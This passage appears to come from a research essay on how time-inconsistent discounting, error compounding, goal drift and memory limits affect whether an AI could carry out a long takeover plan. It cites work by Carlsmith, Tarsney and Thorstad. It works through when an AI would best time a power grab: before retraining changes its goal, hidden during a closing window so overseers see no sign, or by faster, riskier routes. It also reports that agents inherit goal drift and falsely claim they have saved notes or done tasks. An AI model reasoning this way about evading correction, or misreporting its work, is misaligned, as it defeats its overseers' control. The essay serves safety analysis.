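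An instance might also care equally about everything that happens before its own run ends, and not at all about what happens afterwards. Training that rewards a model only for what happens within an episode could produce this attitude, which Lattimore and Hutter call a fixed lifetime. A single agent with a fixed lifetime is time-consistent, but a chain of such instances is not.

An agent with a lifetime of 20 steps would finish the early-exit plan and get the 30. If the plan is split between two instances that run for ten steps each, the 30 comes after the first instance's run has ended. The first instance therefore gives the 30 no value and, at its last opportunity, spends the 10 it has gathered. The second instance would have finished the plan if it had inherited the 10. In the ten-step plan, where the steps take effort and there is nothing to spend along the way, an instance that would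 not last until the end would do no work.

A chain of instances can also postpone forever. If each instance acts for one day but cares about that day and the next, the chain behaves like the agent with a moving horizon that could stop for 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, because each instance leaves the next, larger reward for its successor to collect. This happens only because each instance cares about a day on which its successor acts. If each instance acted on both of the days it cared about, the first would wait a day and take the 2/3, since the 3/4 would come after its run.

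Copies could in principle help one another even if none cares about what happens during another's time. An instance might reason that its predecessor thinks the same way it does, and so will have worked for it only if it now works for its own successor. If every instance reasoned this way, all but the first would benefit from earlier work. But an end-loaded plan has a single payoff, which only the last instance would receive. Training would also tend to remove the habit, because an instance that works for its successor earns less reward in its own episode.

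### Re-weighing, changed goals and plain error

A chain of instances can drop a plan for reasons unrelated to discounting. The next table uses the two-day example to separate three causes that can look the same to an outside observer.

| Cause | Why Tuesday's instance takes the 16 | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Re-weighing | It wants both rewards as much as Monday's instance did, but the 30 is still a day away | Weights tied to dates, or a commitment device |
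| Changed goal | It no longer values what the 30 would bring | Keeping or restoring the old goal |
| Plain error | It wants the 30 but misreads the offer or the note | Checking and correction |

Greater ability should make errors rarer, but it wouldn't stop an instance from re-weighing the plan. Most of the evidence on long AI tasks concerns errors, so we can infer little about re-weighing from rapid progress on those tasks.

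### How small lapses add up

If an agent completes each step correctly with probability p, and errors are independent and permanent, it completes all N steps correctly with probability p^N. With an error rate of 1 per cent per step, the chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes, and to 13 per cent at 200 steps.

| Lapses per step | Intact after 20 steps | After 200 steps | After 2,000 steps |
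|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 82% | 13% | almost none |
| 0.1 per cent | 98% | 82% | 14% |
| 0.01 per cent | 99.8% | 98% | 82% |

This arithmetic leaves out recovery. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models its effect by assuming that each step has a 3 per cent chance of introducing an error, and that an uncorrected error has a 5 per cent chance per step of ruining the run. An agent that never corrects its errors then has less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 200 steps. With a 50 per cent chance of correcting an outstanding error at each step, an agent lasts that long about 60 per cent of the time. A chain of instances could be good at recovering, because a new instance may notice a mistake that its predecessor had stopped looking for.

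Errors can also lead to more errors. One coding agent based on GPT-4 eventually succeeded with 90.5 per cent of its edits, but with only 57.2 per cent after a failed edit. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues that this makes success fall faster with task length than it would if errors were independent. Its example, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8 per cent of short tasks and 22.2 per cent of tasks about four times as long. Independent errors would have given 33 per cent. That model seems unusual, though. The average across all ten models tested fell from 76.3 to 50.5 per cent, while independent errors would have given about 34 per cent for a model that started at 76.3.

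In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute that a person would need for the task. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks, giving it a half-life of one hour. In 2026 he concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on.

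Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the usual data can't settle this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, plots an agent's success rate against the length of the task. For one value of its slope, the curve METR fits is

1/(1 + t/h),

where t is the task's length and h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. This is Sozou's hyperbola again, and it can arise in the same way, by averaging over tasks that each have their own constant risk of failure.

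The choice of curve matters a lot for very long plans. On a task ten times as long as h, an agent with a half-life succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time, while the hyperbola gives 9 per cent. An overseer who didn't know how difficult a particular power grab would be should use the averaged curve, which gives the higher figure. Repeated runs of the same task can help show how the risk of failure changes during it. For the five frontier models in METR's first data release, Zhao finds signs that this risk rises on average during a task, though the same pattern could appear if human working time were only a loose measure of difficulty.

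h has been growing quickly, whatever the shape of the curve. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that in METR's November 2026 update the leading models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it would reach ten weeks in about a year. The models still fell short of people on work that requires judgement and has no checkable answer, and a power grab would probably involve a good deal of such work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add, in the full title of METR's own report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

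### Remembering a plan and acting on it

A later instance must both find the plan in its notes and act on it at the right moment. Psychologists call the second ability prospective memory, and language models are much worse at it than at recall. In *TriggerBench* (2026), models retrieved information almost perfectly from 100,000 tokens of text, but their ability to act on a stored intention without a reminder declined sharply.

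*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) simulated a week in 80 steps. At each step the agent had to continue an everyday activity and decide whether anything else was due, such as taking medicine at nine in the evening or booking an appointment when a slot opened. Some tasks carried over from one day to another, and some changed or lapsed. The best method scored 65.1 per cent on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong actions, and an agent with a running to-do list scored 62.8 per cent. The methods that caught more tasks often did so by acting too readily, which would be a serious fault in a plan that depended on secrecy. GPT-5.4 was among the strongest models tested, so the best models of late 2026 may do better.

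An instance can also end its run believing that it has arranged the next step when it has not. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) sent models 293 requests for later action, such as a reminder the next morning. With no tools and no information about when they would run again, four small open models promised something they had no means of doing, or reported it as done, in 45.9 per cent of their responses. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4 per cent. When the small models had a tool for saving notes, they still falsely claimed in 10.4 per cent of their responses that they had saved something.

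These failures are errors, and better models make fewer of them. But they also show how much a chain of instances depends on its surroundings. Without a scheduler and lasting memory, an instance can't pass anything on, even to a successor that would agree with it.

### Waiting while the goal decays

An AI whose goal may change has a reason to hurry. Further training might alter the goal as a side effect, or its developers might deliberately correct the goal or abandon the model for a newer one. But if the AI waits, it may become more capable and so more likely to succeed. It does best to wait while its chance of success grows by a larger percentage each month than its goal decays.

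Suppose its chance of success is 5 per cent now and rises by 5 percentage points a month, and that each month there is a 12 per cent chance that training replaces its goal with one it considers worthless. Acting after t months is then worth

0.05(1 + t) × 0.88^t

of what certain success would be worth now. This is highest after seven months, when the chance of success is 40 per cent. If the monthly chance of losing the goal is 30 per cent, the AI should act after two months, with only a 15 per cent chance of success. Frequent retraining could therefore provoke earlier attempts that are more likely to fail.

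This kind of waiting is time-consistent because a constant risk of losing the goal works like exponential discounting with δ = 0.88. An instance that still has the goal after seven months will therefore act as planned.

Gradual change is different, because an AI may hardly mind a small change in its goal but strongly mind a large one. Suppose the chances of success are the same as before, but the goal shifts a little every month. If an AI's goal is d months of drift away from an instance's own, the outcome it chooses is worth d² per cent less to that instance. One month's drift therefore removes 1 per cent of the value, and ten months' drift removes all of it. The first instance would like a successor to act after five months, when the chance of success is 30 per cent. But that successor measures drift from its own goal. Waiting another month would raise the chance to 35 per cent and lose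 only 1 per cent of the outcome's value, so it waits. Later instances do the same until success is certain, after 19 months, when the result is worth nothing to the first instance. If the instances foresaw this, one of them would act within seven months.

Goal decay might not make an AI hurry, for several reasons. The AI might protect its goal by influencing its own training or binding its successors, though this would remove the urgency only if it learned to do so before it could seize power. It might have no fixed goal, or might not mind its goal changing. It might also get more of what it wants by trading or bargaining openly, especially while it is weaker than the people and institutions it would have to defeat.

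Another reply is that any AI with a real chance of taking control would be rational enough to time its attempt well, but this is doubtful where the AI's own future selves are concerned. Training rewards a model for understanding the world and completing tasks, but may never test how it deals with a successor that wants something slightly different. Even an AI that reasoned well about everything else might move too early through overconfidence, or wait too long.

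### Inheriting another agent's drift

A later instance can also change its goal without retraining, because of what it reads in the record. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits, while using news and messages to pressure them to reduce emissions instead. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted away from the assigned goal, but all the newer models kept to it.

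The researchers then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally took it further. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the right goal. In a harder test, the agents inherited a record that began with a long phase of cutting emissions as a means to later profit. Most invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old holdings, and only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps.

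The record can also keep a plan going. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed its standing instructions and told it to minimise emissions instead. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. An instance that inherits a long record of work towards a goal may continue that work just because earlier instances were doing it, even if its own discounting favours stopping. The same tendency makes the plan fragile, because if one instance departs from it, later instances can do the same.

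These tests used ten runs each, and a second simulation, set in a hospital emergency room, suggested that the effect depends heavily on the environment. Menon and colleagues also warn that an agent's inability to pursue a goal steadily over a long context currently limits the harm it could do by deception, and that an agent that resisted drift would not have this limit.

### The 20-step wait

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) came closer to testing how agents weigh time. It adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, the agent could take a reward of 1 and end the run, or wait. If it waited through all 20, it got 2. The study covered 84,540 runs with eight models and varied whether the agent could see what others did, whether it had to question itself before acting, and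 what character it played.

The agent held out to the end in about 82 per cent of runs. A constant lapse rate of 1 per cent per step would give the same total, but the lapses weren't evenly spread. The agent took the reward at the first opportunity in 6.2 per cent of runs, about a third of all lapses, and the risk of lapsing stayed low after that.

GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku rarely gave in at any stage. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-OSS-20B gave in mostly at the start. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had an early peak and another in the last six steps. Bogdanov and colleagues classified the reasons for 13,780 of the exits, of which 4,545 were Gemini's and 15 were GPT-4o-mini's.

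The character an agent played mattered even more. At any given step, the odds of stopping were 8.65 times as high for agents playing a child as for those playing an adult, and 5.6 times as high for those playing an elderly person. Agents whose character craved marshmallows had about four times the odds of those whose character had no stated liking for them. Seeing other agents' choices made almost no difference to the exit rate, and compulsory self-questioning raised the odds of stopping by about 10 per cent. Without the role-playing instructions, nearly every agent waited to the end, so most of the exits seem to reflect the part the model was playing.

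An impatient agent would choose the early exits. With δ at 1, an agent takes the reward immediately if its β is below 1/2. A hyperbolic agent does so if its k is above 0.05 per step. But discounting can't explain the late exits. The immediate reward is always 1, while the 2 gets closer with every step, so an agent that prefers to wait at the start has more reason to wait later. In one run, GPT-4o-mini, playing an adult, took the reward after 17 of the 20 minutes. An agent too impatient to wait three more minutes for the 2 would have taken the 1 at the start.

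The late exits must have another cause, such as chance variation in the model's output or imitation of human writing. In the first six steps, agents that gave in wrote most often about craving. In the last six, 42 per cent of those that gave in wrote about costs and benefits and 20 per cent about fatigue. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models were most likely reproducing the way people write about self-control, since a model doesn't get tired of waiting.

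So the experiment measures impatience and persistence, but it could not have detected a preference reversal caused by time-inconsistent discounting. Detecting one would require an immediate reward that grows along the way, as it does in the early-exit plan. The experiment was also limited because its rewards were imaginary and waiting required no effort. The models were mostly small or old by the standards of late 2026, and their training data probably included the original test and its moral. Each agent also had the record of its earlier choices in its context, so no plan passed to a fresh instance.

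### Ten thousand agents and an assigned goal

In September 2026 OpenAI showed that a very large number of instances can work towards one distant result. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents, running at the same time, solved a problem about the equations of fluid flow. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI replaced the underlying model with a further-trained version during the run, and the work continued.

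Much of the continuity came from people. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The staff chose the problem and gave different versions of it to separate groups of agents. After nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem, the staff moved agents from other work and gave them the solution. They used another AI system to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and fed these back in new prompts.

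The run also avoided most of the difficulties that time-inconsistency creates. Agents working at the same time are equally far from an outcome on Saturday, so they give it the same weight even if they discount hyperbolically. Dividing the work also shortened the wait. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would put in about a century of agent time, but the result was never more than four days away. And OpenAI describes nothing that an agent could have gained for itself by abandoning the proof.

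Each group received the problem in its prompt, so no agent had to choose the goal or prefer its distant payoff to something nearer. The staff could also restate the goal whenever the work lost direction. In a power grab that the AIs had chosen themselves, a new instance would have to find the goal in its own preferences or in its predecessors' notes. It would then have to keep wanting the result while its overseers gave it other work.

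## Which power grabs a time-inconsistent agent could still carry through

An AI will carry out a power grab that nobody assigned to it only if it values the reward more than what it gives up to get it. Some kinds of discounting require a far larger reward than others.

### Fifty steps and one payoff

In one example, a plan has 50 steps that each cost 1, at delays of 0 to 49, and a single payoff at a delay of 50. The agent can drop the plan at any point but can't pause it. The smallest payoff that will get the agent to start is the perceived cost of the steps divided by the payoff's weight.

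| Discounting | Perceived cost at the start | Weight of the payoff | Smallest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Present bias, β = 1/2, δ = 1 | 25.5 | 0.5 | 51 |
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1 + 0.1D) | 18.34 | 0.167 | about 110 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | 9.95 | 0.00515 | about 1,930 |

With present bias, the first step counts in full and the other 49 count half, so the perceived cost is 1 + 24.5 = 25.5, and 25.5/0.5 = 51. For the hyperbolic agent, the perceived cost is

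1 + 1/1.1 + 1/1.2 + … + 1/5.9 = 18.34,

and the payoff has a weight of 1/6, so the agent needs 18.34 × 6, or about 110. For the exponential agent, the perceived cost is

(1 − 0.9^50)/(1 − 0.9) = 9.95,

and dividing this by 0.9^50 gives about 1,930.

Steady impatience is a much bigger obstacle to this plan than inconsistency is. The exponential agent needs a payoff more than 17 times as large as the hyperbolic agent does, even though the two discount a single step almost equally. The gap widens as plans get longer. For a 100-step plan, the four agents need payoffs of 100, 101, about 269 and about 376,000.

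Inconsistency itself does not raise these figures. An agent that fixed the same hyperbolic weights to calendar dates would be consistent, and it would also need a payoff of 110 to start. Inconsistency can stop a plan only if the weights later shift against the plan, and they shift in its favour when the steps are equal. Inconsistency can matter more when the steps are uneven, but its effect is still limited. With β at 1/2 and no exits along the way, a payoff of 100, twice the total cost, is enough however the costs are arranged.

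The comparison depends on the discount rate. A consistent agent with δ at 0.99 needs a payoff of about 65, and one with δ at 0.999 needs 51.3, about the same as the present-biased agent. If each step took a day, a hyperbolic agent with the k of 0.0016 estimated for Claude and Gemini would need about 52. If that estimate is right, discounting would hardly deter these models from a 50-day plan.

Developers might still want to make an AI more impatient. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) argues that models that care only about reward within the current training episode would generally be less ambitious than models with very long-term goals. An AI can more easily achieve nearly all of a time-limited goal without destructive power-seeking. But the more developers rely on a short horizon for safety, the more certain they need to be that the AI has one.

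### When the motive is weak

A motive is weak when its payoff is small relative to the costs. In the 50-step plan, an agent that values the payoff at 40 never starts, even if it doesn't discount at all. At 50.5, present bias stops it. At 60, present bias no longer stops it but the hyperbolic discounting does, and at 1,000 only the exponential discounting does. Present bias therefore changes the outcome only when the payoff exceeds the total cost by less than 2 per cent.

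Ordinary risk stops many more agents whose motivation is weak. If the plan has an even chance of failing at the end, an agent that doesn't discount needs a payoff of 100 instead of 50, not counting any harm that failure would do to it.

Carlsmith offers a framework for weighing such considerations. He compares an AI's best plan for seeking power with its best alternative, and names four attitudes that matter. Ambition is how much the AI values the power it would get, and inhibition is how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way. Failure aversion is how much it dislikes trying and failing, and satisfaction is how much it likes the alternative. Write these as A, I, F and S, and let p be the chance of success. As a rough sum, the AI seeks power if

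p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S.

Carlsmith doesn't assume that an AI would strictly calculate this sum, but it helps show where discounting enters. In an end-loaded plan, the inhibitions and some of what the AI gives up come early, while the power comes last, so discounting reduces ambition the most. But it can also reduce failure aversion, because the consequences of being caught may come well after the act. A present-biased AI might take a risk today that it would refuse if the punishment were immediate.

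Carlsmith's earlier essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* uses an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom to show how much the effect of a weak motive depends on the risk and effort of gaining power. An AI that has to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. This makes sense only if taking over involves almost no risk or effort. Suppose the AI is 99.9 per cent sure of its paperclip, and an attempt to take over has a 1 per cent chance of ending with the AI shut down and the paperclip destroyed. Even if success made the AI certain, the attempt would lower the chance of having a paperclip from 99.9 to 99 per cent.

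Carlsmith adds a version in which you want to make one paperclip and also to spend the next week with your family. Taking over would require a month away, hacking and building infrastructure, so you would probably stay home and accept being slightly less sure about the paperclip. Any discounting strengthens this choice, because the week with your family comes before any benefit from taking over.

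A weak motive could be enough for an AI capable enough to take over easily and in many ways, because it could ignore the risk of failure and choose a route that its inhibitions allowed. Such an AI might also need only a few quick steps, which would leave little time for its preferences to reverse. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on this case, and that the incentives are much less clear for an AI that might fail.

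### Plans that pay along the way

Unlike the 50-step plan, which gives the agent nothing until the end, a real power grab may benefit the agent along the way. An AI that gains computing power can often use it the same day, and influence over one person may help it with its current task as well as its final aim.

In a ten-step plan with a cost of 1 per step, an agent with β = 1/2 needs a payoff of 11. If each step immediately returns 0.6 of its cost, the net cost per step is only 0.4, and the agent needs

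0.4/0.5 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.4.

If each return comes one step later, the agent counts it at half weight and needs 5. In the 50-step plan, immediate returns of 0.6 reduce all four thresholds by 60 per cent, to 20, 20.4, 44 and about 772. If the returns were greater than the costs, the agent would take every step even with no interest in the final payoff.

An AI could therefore gain a good deal of power without a long-term plan. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* notes that some takeovers might begin with AIs that only want somewhat more freedom, more resources or better odds of survival, as in much human power-seeking. Carlsmith expects them to aim directly at takeover at some point. If that last stage required a large sacrifice, inconsistent discounting might stop them, but they would already have whatever power they had gained by then.

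Early usefulness also makes quitting more tempting if the agent must abandon the plan to get the full benefit of what it has. Suppose each of the ten steps still returns 0.6 immediately, but also adds 0.6 to a store that the agent can spend only by leaving. After nine steps, the store is worth 5.4. The last step brings a net loss of 0.4, so an agent with β = 1/2 will finish only if half the payoff is at least 5.4 + 0.4 = 5.8. This requires a payoff of at least 11.6, slightly more than when the steps returned nothing.

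If the payoff is 8, a naive agent starts the plan, because the payoff is above the 4.4 it needs to start. After five steps, it values finishing at 4 − 0.4 − 0.8 = 2.8 but can leave with 3, so it leaves. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would leave and never starts. A consistent agent that doesn't discount finishes the plan.

Early gains therefore help or hinder a power grab depending on whether the AI can use them without giving up the plan. It can run calculations on stolen computers without losing them, but any stolen money it spends is no longer available for a later step. Using the gains could also reveal the theft. If the AI had to hide them until the end, its plan would be closer to the original one, whose rewards came at the end.

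Lawful work can also bring an AI rewards along the way. A commenter on Carlsmith's earlier essay argues that an AI with unusual goals might do better to sell its services and buy what it wants than to fight for control, since fighting is wasteful and the AI could lose everything. If lawful work earned the AI 0.5 per step and the 50-step plan left no time for it, the AI would in effect give up 1.5 per step by following the plan, and the four thresholds would rise to 75, 76.5, about 165 and about 2,895. Regular rewards for lawful work might therefore deter an impatient AI from a slow power grab. Another commenter replies, however, that AIs could also come to dominate people by legal means, such as persuasion and lobbying.

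### Faster and riskier plans

An impatient agent that refuses a slow plan may accept a faster one. The next table keeps the total cost at 50 but spreads it over fewer steps. The payoff always comes one step after the last cost.

| Discounting | 50 steps of 1 | Ten steps of 5 | One step of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Present bias, β = 1/2 | 51 | 55 | 100 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | 110 | 72 | 55 |
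| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | 1,930 | 93 | 56 |

The order of the obstacles reverses as the plan gets shorter. Impatience is the greatest obstacle to the 50-step plan, but present bias is the greatest obstacle to doing everything at once, because it doubles the weight of whatever the agent has to bear immediately. A present-biased AI would therefore want to spread the work out, while a steadily impatient one would want to hurry.

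Hurrying usually adds risk. Suppose the ten-step plan has only a 10 per cent chance of success, while the 50-step plan is certain to work. An agent that doesn't discount always prefers the slow plan, which takes the same effort and succeeds ten times as often. The exponential agent would start the risky plan for a payoff of about 934, less than half of what it would need to start the safe one. Even if failure brought a loss of 50 when the payoff would have come, the agent would need only about 1,384.

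Making an AI more impatient could therefore replace a patient, well-hidden attempt with a hasty one. That may be an improvement, since a hasty attempt is more likely to fail and overseers can learn from the failure. But it would be worse if a failed attempt could do great harm.

### When the window is closing

The examples so far assume that the agent cannot pause. If it can delay the start without penalty, inconsistency becomes a much greater obstacle. A naive agent with β = 1/2 then never begins the 50-step plan, whatever the payoff, just as it never began the ten-step one.

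The naive hyperbolic agent now needs a payoff of 305 to start immediately, instead of 110. Waiting one step reduces the perceived cost by 1 − 1/6, or 0.83, since the agent avoids a step at full weight and adds one at a weight of 1/6. Waiting also lowers the payoff's weight from 1/6 to 1/6.1. The resulting loss in the payoff's perceived value outweighs the saving only if the payoff is more than 305. The exponential agent still needs 1,930, because if a plan like this is worth starting at all for a consistent discounter, it is worth starting now.

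A deadline removes this protection. An AI might face one because its developers are about to replace it or repair a security flaw. If it has 60 days to complete 50 daily steps, the present-biased agent waits ten days and then works without a break, provided the payoff is at least 51. The hyperbolic agent does the same if the payoff is between 110 and 305. During the first ten days, overseers who looked only at the AI's actions would see no sign of the plan.

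If the window is too short for the slow plan, the agent has to use a faster one or none. This would hinder a present-biased agent if it had to do everything in one day, because it would then need a payoff of 100. It would make little difference to the exponential agent, which preferred the faster plans anyway. Overseers who plan to close a security gap would do better not to announce the date, because a deadline gives a procrastinating AI a reason to act.

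### Is power worth its cost to most agents?

All these thresholds leave open how much an AI would value power. Many arguments about AI risk appeal to instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as power and survival, are useful for almost any goal. Philosophers disagree about how much we can predict from that idea.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the idea that they will. He models an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome. A position in the tree gives the agent more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney proves that if one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose it. If that position extends the agent's possibilities in every direction, as extra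 money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept a small enough risk to get it.

But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable mainly wants protection from the worst ones, while one that is hard to please wants to be able to bring about its few favourites.

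Tarsney thinks the idea predicts more if an AI has a good chance of near-absolute power, which would tempt most agents unless pursuing it had very serious downsides or their prospects were already very good. The idea may predict little in a world of many powerful rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life.

Two of Tarsney's assumptions matter for inconsistent agents. One is that the agent is certain that its utilities won't change and that it will keep maximising them. Without this assumption, more options can be worse than fewer. In the two-day example, if someone offers the agent a guaranteed 30 on Wednesday in exchange for giving up its choice between the 16 and the 30, and makes the offer on Monday, no agent of Tarsney's kind would prefer the guarantee, because keeping the choice leaves the 30 available. A sophisticated hyperbolic agent would prefer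 it, because it knows it would otherwise take the 16. A naive agent would be indifferent between the guarantee and the choice.

The other assumption is that utility depends only on the final outcome. Losses along the way and the time a plan takes count only if the description of the outcome includes them. A consistently impatient agent fits this model, since it can assign a low utility to late success and never revise that utility. But some of Tarsney's results also assume that an unknown agent is equally likely to favour any outcome. That wouldn't be true of agents known to prefer early outcomes, so those results could overstate how attractive they find power that takes a long time to win.

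Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical. He separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve their goals, that they will pursue it, and that they will pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. The danger requires the third claim, and he argues that the evidence for the first doesn't establish it. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

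One of Thorstad's targets is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. It shows, roughly, that under most rearrangements of an agent's rewards, the agent does at least as well by keeping its options open, and so by avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that someone who would help an old lady across the street isn't likely to harm her just because there are many more ways to harm her than to help her. He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. By the same theorem, most agents would then tend to go there.

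This is a good objection to inferring an AI's motives by counting possible ones, but it leaves open which motives training produces. Thorstad thinks that capable models understand morality too well to go badly wrong. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that it knows what is wrong with the plan, but it is much weaker evidence of how an agent would weigh such reasons against its goal during a long task.

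The formal results he criticises, by Turner and colleagues, also assume that the agent has a fixed discount factor, γ, which excludes time-inconsistent agents. Their theorem holds for any γ from 0 up to, but not including, 1, so it covers even very impatient agents. They also conjecture that agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but only when γ is close to 1. An agent with a γ of 0.9 might avoid shutdown, as the theorem suggests, and still refuse to spend 50 steps gathering resources for a payoff of less than 1,930.

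An older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which Thorstad (2024) discusses in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, has an agent that adds up utility over a fixed number of steps without discounting. The agent will strip resources from one region if it can gain more elsewhere. Because a gain counts the same at the last step as at the first, the agent accepts any delay that increases the total. An agent that discounted steeply might leave those resources alone if the gain came much later.

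These assumptions matter most for an AI that would need a long, demanding and uncertain plan to take control, and such an AI's incentive to seek power is already in doubt before any discounting. Carlsmith and Tarsney find the incentive strongest for an AI that could take control quickly and safely, where the assumptions matter least.
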